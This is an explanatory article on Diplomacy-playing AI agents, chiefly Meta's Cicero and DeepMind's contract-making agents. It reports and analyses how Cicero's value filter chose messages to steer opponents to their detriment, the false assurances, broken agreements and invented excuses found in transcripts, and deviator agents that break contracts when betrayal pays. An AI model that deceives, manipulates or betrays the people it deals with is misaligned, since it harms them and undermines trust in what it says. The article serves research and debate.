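Their comments on BRBot are more informative because they describe what one would expect from a best response to an imitation model. One expert thought it succeeded mainly when its neighbours made severe mistakes. Another said it signalled friendship to every other player at once, which told them nothing, and then attacked whenever it had an opportunity. The third found many of its support orders nonsensical. These orders may result from overfitting, since BRBot tries to exploit the imitation model's habits even when no real person shares them.

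One expert complained that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined, and that it often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. Its model describes people in general, so it may be slow to detect that a particular player isn't interested in an alliance.

The results against other agents are statistically much clearer. Bakhtin and colleagues played 1,000 games for each agent they tested, drawing all seven players at random from that agent and a fixed set of eight others. Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot. Each figure has a standard error of one point, so Diplodocus-High's 10-point lead over BRBot is about seven times the standard error of the difference.

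However, the choice of opponents favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight agents used DiL-piKL themselves, two searched for an equilibrium, and one played a best response to the imitation model. None simply imitated people, which is the behaviour BRBot had trained to exploit. Diplodocus had trained against players who combine human habits with planning, as most of these opponents did. The test shows convincingly that trusting the imitation model less helps against such opponents, but whether it helps against people depends on how closely they resemble these agents.

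Evidence from the card game Hanabi suggests that they may. Hanabi players work as a team, and each can see everybody's cards except their own. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested a related method called piKL3 in two large experiments with human players. It did better than an ordinary best response to an imitation model, which is the same kind of agent as BRBot, Diplodocus's rival. But Hanabi players have no reason to exploit one another, so this result supports the method more as a way to cooperate with people than as a way to profit from their mistakes.

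Given these results, Diplodocus's more sceptical model was probably better than BRBot's, but we can't tell from the tournament how much better it was against people. The method also needs a great deal of human data to build the anchor policy, which the Hanabi researchers name as the main limitation. They suggest adapting the penalty to each person over repeated games, which Diplodocus didn't do. It used the same anchor policy and the same mix of types for beginners and experts, and could tell them apart only by their moves.

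## How did Cicero use conversation to predict and influence people?

Diplodocus could judge the other players' intentions only by their moves. In full-press Diplomacy, an agent can also use what the other players say and reply to them. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) presented Cicero as the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, published in *Science* in December 2022. Most of the detail is in the paper's supplement (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

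Cicero combines a planner much like the one in Diplodocus with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers took a model trained on internet text and trained it further on almost 12.9 million messages from 40,408 webDiplomacy games. The planner chooses Cicero's moves and the moves it will try to get others to make, and the language model writes messages based on these choices.

### One turn, step by step

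During each negotiation period, Cicero repeats six steps:

1. Predict: an imitation model estimates each player's orders from the board, recent moves and Cicero's own conversations. Cicero keeps 35 likely sets of orders per player, and their probabilities become the anchor policy.
2. Plan: DiL-piKL adjusts these predictions on the assumption that players also want to score well. Cicero then picks the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions.
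3. Choose an intent: before writing to a player, Cicero combines its own planned orders with a set of orders that it would like that player to give.
4. Write: the language model generates candidate messages that fit the intent and the conversation so far.
5. Filter: a series of checks removes messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.
6. Replan: whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it updates its plan. When time runs out, it plays the latest one.

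Conversations in Diplomacy are private, which complicates Cicero's planning. If Cicero and Austria agree on a surprise attack on Turkey, Cicero mustn't predict that Turkey will defend against it, because Turkey doesn't know about the plan. Cicero therefore considers one opponent at a time, using only its conversation with that player. It predicts the other five players' moves using a policy learned through self-play.

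This gives Cicero six separate forecasts, but its opponents make private deals with one another. For example, if Germany has promised to support a French attack, the two will choose the same target, though Cicero doesn't know which. Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of the six players' orders and gives more weight to those that fit together as coordinated moves usually do.

It then chooses its own orders *a* to maximise

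*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the expected final score and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person who had had the same conversations would give these orders. Suppose the conversations make one set of orders 90% likely and another 1% likely. Cicero still prefers the second if it is worth at least 0.003 · log 90, or 1.35 percentage points, more. What Cicero has said therefore influences its moves, but it will depart from the agreed plan for a fairly small gain.

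The network that estimates scores takes no messages as input, because simulating conversations in millions of training positions would have required too much computation. The researchers instead trained it by self-play with an anchor policy for all seven players' moves together. People's moves reflect deals they have made, so this policy preserves some of the effects of negotiation. A Cicero-style agent playing alone against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves scored 55% with this network and 47% with one trained by the method used for Diplodocus.

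### How a thank-you note can fool an imitation model

An imitation model that reads messages can be misled by a false one, a weakness that a no-press model doesn't have. Brown and colleagues demonstrate this with a position in which the model controls England and gives a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England hasn't agreed to this, but the model now gives an 85% probability to convoying the army to Belgium, which is what Russia wants.

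In the human records, players usually write such a message only after a real agreement, so the message is good evidence that the army will move to Belgium. The model has learned this correlation, but not that the agreement causes both the message and the move. An opponent can get the model to make the move by sending the message without any agreement. People can be persuaded too, but few would act on an agreement they had never made.

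Planning largely removes the problem, because it also accounts for the value of each move. Suppose the Russian message leaves the convoy to Norway with the remaining 15% probability. By the formula above, Belgium has an advantage of 0.003 · log(0.85/0.15), or about half a percentage point of the final score. If Norway is worth over half a percentage point more than Belgium, England still goes to Norway.

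The researchers say that planning eliminates the weakness, but they give only this one example. The protection depends on the value estimates. If two moves wrongly get about the same estimate, a message like Russia's can still determine the choice between them.

### Judging whether to believe a promise

Cicero estimates how people usually act after a conversation like the one it has had with a player, and whether that player would gain by acting differently. It does not run a lie detector on incoming messages.

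The promise of Austrian support against Rumania shows how the two combine. Suppose the imitation model expects Austria to support Turkey 50% of the time if the two haven't spoken, and 90% of the time after a promise. The table gives the chance of support that a Turkish Cicero would predict using its six values of λ, which run from 0.001 to 0.3. (It holds the scores fixed and leaves out an adjustment that Cicero makes to λ in uncertain positions.)

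| Effect of betrayal on Austria's final score | Chance of support without a promise | Chance of support after a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 points | 20% | 47% |
| Gains 0.3 points | 37% | 77% |
| Loses 3 points | 80% | 96% |

A promise raises the estimate in every row, but the estimate is still much lower when Austria has a good reason to break it. In the earlier example, Turkey should attack only if the chance of support is above 50%, and a promise doesn't quite raise it that high when Austria has 3 points at stake.

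Bakhtin and colleagues show the same reasoning in a real position. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and has proposed a truce. If England agrees and offers to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel. It then pulls back its own fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees on condition that France also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

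Later researchers turned this kind of calculation into a warning system for people. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Cicero's value function to measure three signs that an offer is too good to be true:

- Bait: how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the proposer kept the promise.
- Switch: how much worse off a recipient who accepted would be if the proposer broke it.
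- Edge: how much a proposer who planned to break the promise would gain if the recipient accepted.

Austria's offer to Turkey scores 1 centre for bait, 2 for switch and 1 for edge. The researchers trained a classifier on these values and the text of the messages, and tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. When the classifier flagged a message as a lie, it was right 95% of the time, though this figure doesn't count the lies it missed. When a general-purpose language model judged the messages directly, it flagged nearly half of them as lies.

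### Teaching the language model to mean what it writes

The language model learned to write messages for a given intent, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient plan to give. The human records contain no intents, so the researchers had to infer one for each message. The orders that players eventually gave are unreliable labels because players sometimes lie or change their minds. If England promises support and then attacks, for example, labelling the promise with the attack would teach the model to promise support when it plans to attack.

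The researchers avoided this by training a separate model to work out which orders a message implies:

1. They estimated how likely each conversation was to be deceptive. A language model predicted how probable a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn.
2. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model to predict players' orders from the remaining conversations.
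3. They used this model to label every message. After each one, they inserted two invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the model would treat the message as a settled agreement.

The predicted orders included the ones under discussion for 97% of 194 hand-labelled messages, compared with 77% for a simpler version. The lies stayed in the language model's training data, but with labels that matched what they claimed, so the model could learn from them how a sincere player would write.

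During play, Cicero's half of the intent is always the orders it currently plans to give. This makes its messages more honest and helps it coordinate with allies. Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. They judged 93% of the messages written with intents to be consistent with the plan, compared with 83% of those written by a model that knew only the position and the conversation.

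Intents still leave room for false statements. Cicero may change its plan after sending a message, and the formula for choosing its orders only slightly discourages this. Intents also cover only the orders of the two players in the conversation, so they don't control what Cicero writes about other players or past turns. Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths, while *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that it was honest in practice.

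The language model also made many ordinary mistakes, so Cicero checked its messages with several filters:

| Filter | What it removes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nonsense classifiers | Contradictions, wrong place names, non sequiturs and similar errors | 53% of messages in league games |
| Intent check | Messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
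| Value filter | The three worst of eight candidates, when the choice matters enough | Used in about 15% of cases |
| Simple rules | Repetition, very short replies, insults, talk about life outside the game | About 15% of a sample of raw messages |

The intent check is the main safeguard against messages that contradict the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the contradictions and also removed 24% of the other messages. Experts had found only 20 contradictions in the test set, so the 65% figure is quite uncertain.

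### Scoring a message by what the recipient will do next

Cicero can first influence a player when it chooses which orders to propose. It considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely option, according to both its forecast and a model of what people tend to discuss. From these, it proposes the orders that are best for itself.

For example, suppose Germany has a 50% chance of holding, a 20% chance of supporting Cicero's attack and a 1% chance of abandoning Munich. Cicero might gain most if Germany abandoned Munich, but that option falls below the 5% threshold, so Cicero asks for support. The forecast assigns higher probabilities to moves that benefit Germany, so proposals will often be good for both players, even though Cicero doesn't look for the option that is best for Germany.

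The value filter goes further by predicting how the wording of a message would change the recipient's moves. The researchers added it because a model that writes honestly about its plans can warn its victims. They compare this to announcing that you are about to play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The filter works as follows:

1. The language model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each candidate *m*, the imitation model predicts the recipient's orders as if Cicero had sent it.
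3. DiL-piKL adjusts this prediction, giving a policy π(*b* | *m*) over the recipient's possible orders *b*.
4. Cicero calculates the value of the message as the expected score of its own planned orders *a* against that policy:

   *V*(*m*) = Σ π(*b* | *m*) · *u*(*a*, *b*)

5. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of the final score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the three worst. It picks one of the others at random.

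Cicero's orders stay the same throughout this calculation, so messages differ in value only because they lead the recipient to act differently. The recipient in the model doesn't know Cicero's orders and responds only to the message.

Suppose Cicero plays Austria and plans to seize Bulgaria. It expects a final score of 16% if the Turkish army attacks Rumania and 13% if the army stays to defend. Three of its eight candidates might look like this, with invented probabilities:

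| Message to Turkey | Chance that Turkey attacks Rumania | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes Turkey luck against Russia | 70% | 15.1% |
| Asks about Turkey's plans | 50% | 14.5% |
| Admits that Austria wants Bulgaria | 10% | 13.3% |

The gap of 1.8 points is large enough to trigger the filter. If the admission is among the three worst candidates, Cicero discards it. The good wishes pass the filter, although they help Austria only by making Turkey less careful, which they can do without containing a false statement.

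In a case like this, the filter fits the definition of manipulation, because Cicero chooses a message for its effect on Turkey's moves, to Turkey's detriment. If Austria planned to support the attack instead, the same calculation would favour messages that made Turkey confident enough to attack, and both players would gain. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the filter chooses messages that influence the recipient's policy to Cicero's benefit. They also warn that people could use similar methods outside games, for instance to defraud others.

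The researchers wanted the filter to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the conversation too much. It removed three of eight candidate messages in about 15% of cases, or roughly 6% of all candidates, and Cicero never simply sent the message with the highest value. When human experts preferred one message of a pair, they chose the one the filter had kept 62% of the time, so the filter was better than chance (50%) but far from reliable.

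The calculation also looked only one turn ahead. Cicero didn't estimate how a message would affect its relationship with a player later in the game, so the calculation left out any resentment Turkey might feel after losing Bulgaria.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a side effect of the filter in *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to betray someone, the filter rejected all the honest messages about it, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. After a move that annoyed an ally, Cicero often began the next turn by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse, which Cicero had presumably learned from people who really had been away.

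His account doesn't quite match the supplement, where five of the eight candidates always survive the value filter. The other filters may have removed the remaining five, or the model that determines when Cicero writes may have prevented it from sending a message. Either way, Cicero could conceal a plan without writing anything false about it.

### Forty games against people who didn't know

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the 1908 game year. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game.

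Cicero's average sum-of-squares score was 25.8%, or 1.8 times an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that this is more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%, but a high score for Cicero automatically lowers the average of the other six players. If Cicero's results varied as much from game to game as Diplodocus-High's, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points, which still puts Cicero clearly above an equal share.

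Cicero came tenth of all 83 participants by average score, but six of the nine above it had played only one game. It was in the top 10% of those who played more than once, and second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Within the league, Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that ranked players by their three best games.

The researchers didn't tell players which games included an agent, though the website said that it took part in AI research and that people could play against agents in certain modes. Brown and colleagues say they kept this secret because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected people who recognised it to treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. After the study, the researchers informed all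 participants and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

No message during the games suggested that a player had recognised Cicero as an AI. One person said after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody followed this up. Short turns probably helped Cicero pass as human, since people in a hurry also send confused messages.

Hiding that Cicero was a program made the test fairer in one respect, because its model of people came from conversations between people. But the results don't show how well it would predict or persuade someone who knew what it was. The 82 people it played also hadn't agreed beforehand to negotiate with a program that chose messages partly for their effect on them.

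### Did Cicero win by talking?

To find out which parts of Cicero mattered, the researchers tested modified versions, each playing alone against six opponents in 280 games per match-up. The opponents were either six imitation agents, which copied human moves and messages, or six standard Ciceros. The standard errors were between about 1 and 2 points.

| Lone agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
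|---|---|---|
| Standard Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Writes without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Judges positions with a network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |

Cicero did far better against the imitation agents when it could send messages, but what it wrote hardly mattered. It even did slightly better without intents and filters, because it could send more messages. In human games, allies write to each other a lot, and the imitation agents had learned to treat many friendly messages as a sign of friendship. The same confusion of cause and effect let Russia redirect the English army with a thank-you note.

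Six copies of Cicero were much harder to influence through conversation. Against them, removing all of Cicero's conversation lowered its score by 3.8 points, while replacing its value network lowered it by 6.1, so judging positions well mattered more than conversation. But neither set of opponents responds to messages quite as people do, and Brown and colleagues warn that tests against imitation agents may be a poor guide to the quality of conversation.

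The league games offer more direct evidence. The researchers compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. Conversation raised the number of supported moves that Cicero successfully coordinated with another player from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, still below the human players' average of 3.5. The comparison doesn't measure how many points the extra half a move was worth, or any benefit from conversations on earlier turns.

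Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) examined the question independently in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games with Cicero playing all seven powers, and let three of them send messages. In some games these three wrote normally, in others they could send only messages about specific moves, and in others they sent random messages from old games. The best condition added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

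They then ran 24 games, each with two to four people who knew they were playing with an AI. Cicero filled the remaining seats and won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded every player's planned orders before the conversation began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested order that wasn't in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%, although both tried about equally often per message. Some of this gap may be because people were reluctant to take advice from a player they knew was an AI, which wouldn't have affected the league games.

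Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relied mainly on strategy, and the combined evidence supports them. However, neither team tested a silent Cicero against people. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because people tend to distrust a player who never answers, so a silent Cicero might do badly even if the content of its messages had contributed little to its success.

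## Did Cicero deceive people, and does breaking promises pay?

Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to negotiate honestly, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Mike Lewis, one of its developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. But in *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues examine transcripts of Cicero's games and argue that it planned betrayals, broke agreements and told outright lies.

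The dispute is partly about what counts as honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues designed Cicero so that its messages would match the orders it planned at the time of writing. Park and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a player to make promises sincerely and then keep them. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions if it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a person.

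When the journal *Patterns* published the critique, Park said Meta's AI had become "a master of deception", according to Courthouse News. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim of planned deception as fact. Meta told the *New York Post* that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to Prophecy Update (2024), a blog that reposted a Futurism article. This reply doesn't explain the transcripts, but the original paper had already acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

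### Four incidents

The case against Cicero rests mainly on these incidents:

| Cicero's role | What it told a person | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| France | It would defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea | It had already agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, and told Germany it was ready once England felt safe |
| France | It agreed with England to keep an area free of units | It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England |
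| Austria | It agreed with Russia that neither would attack the other | It attacked Russia |
| Not stated | It had been away because it was on the phone with its girlfriend | Its computer system had been down for ten minutes |

The first two incidents come from the same game, which Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Meta's original paper didn't report any of these incidents.

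### The North Sea promise

Cicero's promise to England is the most serious of the four because it came after the agreement with Germany. Cicero may have been lying when it sent the message, it may have been sincere and later changed its plan, or its language model may have produced a typical human sentence that wasn't based on any plan.

The order of the messages suggests a lie. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it was already planning the attack when it offered England protection. Cicero's design makes a lie possible. Its language model receives all of Cicero's conversations as input, so it had the agreement with Germany in its input when it wrote to England. The value filter, which discards some of the messages that would hurt Cicero's plan, would also favour a message that kept England from defending itself.

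But Cicero didn't plan its conversations far enough ahead for the more elaborate scheme that Park and colleagues describe, in which it built a fake alliance so that England would leave itself open to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it considered messages only for their effect on the current turn's moves. It could therefore pick a reassuring message because England would then defend itself less well that turn, but it couldn't plan to win England's trust and use it several turns later.

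A change of plan is also harder to rule out for Cicero than for a person. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and its old plan affects the new one only through what the players have written. It could have planned the attack while writing to Germany, dropped it after a friendly exchange with England, and returned to it after writing to Germany again. Each message would then have matched Cicero's plan at the time. But this explanation requires two reversals, which is plausible only if attacking and defending England were worth almost the same to Cicero.

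The promise may also have had no plan behind it. The intent given to the language model could list only orders for Cicero and England, not a condition such as "if anyone invades", so it couldn't show whether Cicero would really defend England. The model was trained on human games, where a player who is about to attack a neighbour has good reason to reassure it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans caused problems, because people rarely announce such plans honestly, which left the model few honest examples to learn from.

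Cicero's check for messages that contradict its plan might have missed this promise too. For example, a French fleet that moves to the English Channel can later help England hold the North Sea or help Germany take it, so a promise to protect England wouldn't necessarily make that move seem less likely.

The wording of the promise best fits this last explanation, in which the planner chose the attack and the language model supplied the reassurance. The messages alone can't confirm it, because they don't show which orders Cicero was planning when it sent each one or which alternatives its filters rejected. In any case, the person playing England received a false assurance, and the value filter could help such a message through even if the language model was only imitating people.

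### The other three incidents

The agreement to keep an area free of units looks more like a change of plan, because Cicero made it before proposing the attack to Germany. A sincere player who changes plans could still warn the other side, but Cicero's value filter tended to remove such warnings.

After attacking Russia, Cicero explained that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. This explanation is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the language model receives the planned orders without the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. An agent that predicts an attack might well strike first, but Cicero's answer may instead be an excuse of the kind people often give.

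Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend is the clearest example of it copying human talk. The researchers knew that the language model invented details about its personal life because people often discuss theirs during games. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", to reduce the problem, but this excuse got through. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero seem more human. That is possible, but there is no evidence that Cicero chose it for this reason. The researchers are also partly responsible, because they decided not to tell players that they were facing an AI.

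### How often did Cicero send false messages?

These incidents show that Cicero could mislead people, but whether it was "largely honest" depends on how often it did so. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, and Park and colleagues don't estimate what share were deceptive.

The test of Cicero's intent check gives a rough estimate of how often Cicero sent messages that contradicted its plan. The test used 1,013 messages from five games with an early version, and 20 of them (2%) contradicted the plan. The check removed 65% of these 20 and 24% of the others. If the league version wrote contradictory messages as often as the early one, about 0.9% of the messages that passed the check would have contradicted its plan at the time. That is about 48 messages in the league, or 1.2 per game.

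Both sides could therefore be partly right, because Cicero's messages could match its plans about 99% of the time and critics could still find several striking contradictions in 40 games. But the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 20 messages, and it doesn't count sincere promises that Cicero later broke.

### Counting lies and broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the promises Cicero broke with those people broke. They used the 24 games described earlier, in which players knew that some of their opponents were AI agents. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Players had ten minutes per turn, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns. The people and the copies of Cicero sent 27,665 messages.

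The researchers measured deception in three ways:

- Deliberate lies: people marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral.
- Suspected lies: people marked each message they received as true or a lie.
- Broken promises: a program extracted the moves that a player had promised and checked whether the player's final orders included them.

The marking system comes from a 2020 study by Denis Peskov and colleagues, who built a dataset of about 17,000 annotated examples from Diplomacy. They told players that a lie is typically something the speaker knows to be false and says to deceive the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a broader definition that also let players mark a message as a lie if they were being evasive about an alliance.

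The table shows the results and how often attempts at persuasion succeeded in the same games. The other percentages are shares of the messages one group sent to the other.

| Sender and recipient | Deliberate lies | Suspected lies | Broken promises | Successful persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5.3% | – | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | – | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
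| Cicero to Cicero | – | – | 0.6% | 7.0% |

The deliberate lie rates differ from the study's 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people, because the study divides both counts of lies by all the messages that people sent. People sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another, so the published rates exaggerate the difference. If we divide each count by the messages sent to that group, people lied to Cicero 2.7 times as often as to one another, instead of six times.

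Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. Other possible reasons are that Cicero filled more of the seats, and that players may find it easier to lie to a program than to a person, even if both are equally likely to retaliate.

### Why people suspected Cicero more

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the program found that Cicero broke promises less often. In 42 survey responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but only 17% agreed that the AI players did.

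But people were bad at spotting lies. They marked 162 of each other's messages as suspicious, but these included only five of the 45 deliberate lies they sent each other. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three on average. People's suspicions are therefore weak evidence that Cicero was dishonest. Some people may have been reacting to confused or contradictory messages, or to the knowledge that they might be talking to an AI.

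The measure of broken promises also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked it against expert judgements of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, of which only 20 were broken promises, and missed eight others. The program sometimes misread conditional promises. For example, when Italy agreed to retreat if it lost Serbia, the program interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia. It also can't detect a false promise of friendship that doesn't mention any moves.

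The comparison also depends on whether one counts by message or by player. Each Cicero had an average of 1.3 flagged messages per game, almost the same as the human average of 1.4. But Cicero wrote about 205 messages per game for each country it played, compared with 107 for a person, so its broken promises are a smaller share of its messages. A proper comparison of their honesty would require the share of promises each broke, which the study doesn't report.

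### People also break sincere promises

The same study shows that a player can break a promise that was sincere when they made it. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed and marked the message as true, but then moved to Burgundy. In another, England marked its promise to hold London as true and then moved the army to Edinburgh.

These cases may be common. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, experts identified 16 as lies, but the senders had marked only three of those. The other 13 may include changes of plan as well as lies the senders didn't admit. The experts missed another 72 messages that the senders had marked as lies, perhaps because many lies are about relationships rather than specific moves.

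By this standard, Cicero's agreement with England to keep an area free of units was similar to what people do. The program that detects broken promises can't show whether Cicero was sincere, because it compares messages only with the final orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deceptive, since the recipient may still be relying on the promise.

They conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because people persuaded one another about twice as often, and 81% of the successes the program detected were real. The evidence on deception mainly shows that Cicero wasn't unusually treacherous for a Diplomacy player. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

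These figures don't show whether lying helped anyone win. People told Cicero many lies and still lost most of the games, but they might have done even worse by being honest. In their later work on detecting deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues say it is hard to measure what a liar gains and what the victim loses.

### Contracts between agents

A fair test of whether breaking promises pays needs players who differ only in how they treat their promises. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind ran such a test with agents that all used the same networks. The networks had first learned from human games and then improved by the best-response method of Anthony and colleagues. The agents couldn't write messages, but they could make contracts with each other about the next turn's moves. The researchers tested two ways of doing this:

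- Mutual Proposal: the only contract is a peace agreement. Neither side may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both sides propose it.
- Propose-Choose: a contract specifies all the orders that both sides will give. Each agent can offer one contract to every other agent, and then chooses one from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect if both sides choose it.

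In Mutual Proposal, an agent simulates the turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it expects to do better that way. In Propose-Choose, it also has to consider which contracts the other side would accept. It looks for the one with the highest value of

(*v*₁ − *d*₁) × (*v*₂ − *d*₂)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two sides' chances of winning with the contract, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their chances without it. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard way to find a deal that is good for both sides.

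Suppose Austria and Turkey each have a 14% chance of winning without a contract. One contract would raise Austria's chance to 20% and Turkey's to 15%, while another would raise both to 17%. The agents multiply the two players' gains in percentage points, which gives 6 × 1 = 6 for the first contract and 3 × 3 = 9 for the second, so they prefer the second. They also simulate deals with other players, because Turkey has less reason to accept Austria's offer if it can get a better one from Russia.

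When the agents had to keep their contracts, those that could negotiate won more often than those that couldn't, up to 2.49 times as often in Propose-Choose and up to 56% more often in Mutual Proposal. Each agent gained more when it had more others to make contracts with.

### How much a contract breaker gains

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break contracts, which they call *deviators*. A Simple Deviator makes contracts like an honest agent, but then chooses its moves as if the contracts didn't exist. A Conditional Deviator uses the contract to predict its partner:

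1. It makes the same contracts as an honest agent would.
2. It assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and predicts the partner's orders accordingly.
3. It looks for its best orders against this prediction, including orders that break the contract.
4. It breaks the contract if this gives a higher expected score than the best orders that the contract allows.

Austria does this when it seizes Bulgaria. Suppose a contract requires Turkey to attack Rumania with Austrian support. If Turkey is honest, Austria knows for certain that the Turkish army won't stay to defend Bulgaria, so it can attack there with its own units, even if the army would probably have stayed without the contract.

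Against honest agents, Simple Deviators did considerably better than their opponents, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. But these honest agents were very easy to exploit, because they always kept their contracts and continued to make new ones with an agent that had just betrayed them.

### What punishment achieves

The researchers therefore built two kinds of agents that react to betrayal. Binary Negotiators refuse to make any more contracts with an agent that has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents also try to harm it. For the rest of the game, they choose the orders with the highest value of

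*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. In the experiments, α was 1, so reducing the deviator's chance by one percentage point was worth as much as gaining one.

Suppose Austria has betrayed Turkey, which now has two options:

| Turkey's option | Turkey's chance of winning | Austria's chance of winning | Value to a Sanctioning Agent |
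|---|---|---|---|
| Expand elsewhere | 15% | 18% | −3 |
| Attack Austria | 14% | 12% | +2 |

A Sanctioning Agent attacks Austria when an ordinary agent would expand elsewhere. As a result, Austria loses six percentage points and Turkey loses one. The other five players gain seven points between them without helping to punish Austria.

Both reactions made breaking contracts less profitable, and sanctions worked best:

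| Contract breaker | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Deviator | Honest agents that don't react | Wins two to three times as often as an opponent |
| Conditional Deviator | Binary Negotiators | Has a much smaller advantage, or none |
| Conditional Deviator | Mostly Sanctioning Agents | Wins much less often than an opponent |
| Learned Deviator | Six Sanctioning Agents | Wins 1.0% to 1.7% more often than an opponent |

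Conditional Deviators do badly against Sanctioning Agents because they break a contract for even the slightest gain. They often make enemies early in the game and then have to face them for the rest of it. The Learned Deviator in the last row is more patient. It behaves honestly until two conditions hold, and then switches to behaving like a Conditional Deviator:

- The immediate gain from breaking a contract is above a certain threshold.
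- The other players' ability to punish it is below another threshold.

The Learned Deviator estimates the danger of punishment as the smaller of two numbers: its strongest contract partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of everyone except the two of them. The estimate is low when the partner is weak, because a weak partner can't do much damage. A very strong partner may be dangerous, but the estimate is also low if the two of them are the only serious contenders, because the partner already has good reason to attack.

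The researchers tried many combinations of the two thresholds, playing over 40,000 games with each. Even the best version kept 99.8% of its contracts in Mutual Proposal and 99.7% in Propose-Choose. In the Mutual Proposal games where it broke one, it did so on turn 82 of 101 on average. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but it waited for favourable positions and might have won many of these games anyway, so the 53% doesn't show how much betrayal helped.

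### Why sanctions may not last

Sanctions kept the agents mostly honest, but an agent that punishes others reduces its own chances of winning. In the example, Turkey would do better by leaving the punishment to another player. If every player did this, sanctions would do little to deter deviation.

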